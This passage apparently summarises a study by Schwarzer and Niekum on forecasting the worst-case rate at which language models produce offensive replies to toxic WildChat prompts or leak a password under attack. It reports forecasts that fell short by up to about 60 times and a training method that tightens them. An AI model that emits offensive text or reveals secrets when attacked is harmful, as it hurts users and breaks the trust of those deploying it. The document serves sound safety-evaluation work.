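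They tested the forecasts on WildChat prompts that the dataset's creators had marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The worst-case forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because its error was large, they fitted the line to 250 prompts and forecast the worst case among 2,050 others. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, even though they had split the prompts at random and so satisfied the assumption that both sets come from the same distribution.

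Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its highest scores follow the line more closely. In a game where the model has to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about 60. A gentler version of the training, used on the toxic prompts, reduced it by a factor of 3.2. The method also worked when the evaluation set contained only the mildest type of attack, but the training needed examples of the other types, so it does not help with a kind of context that nobody has anticipated.
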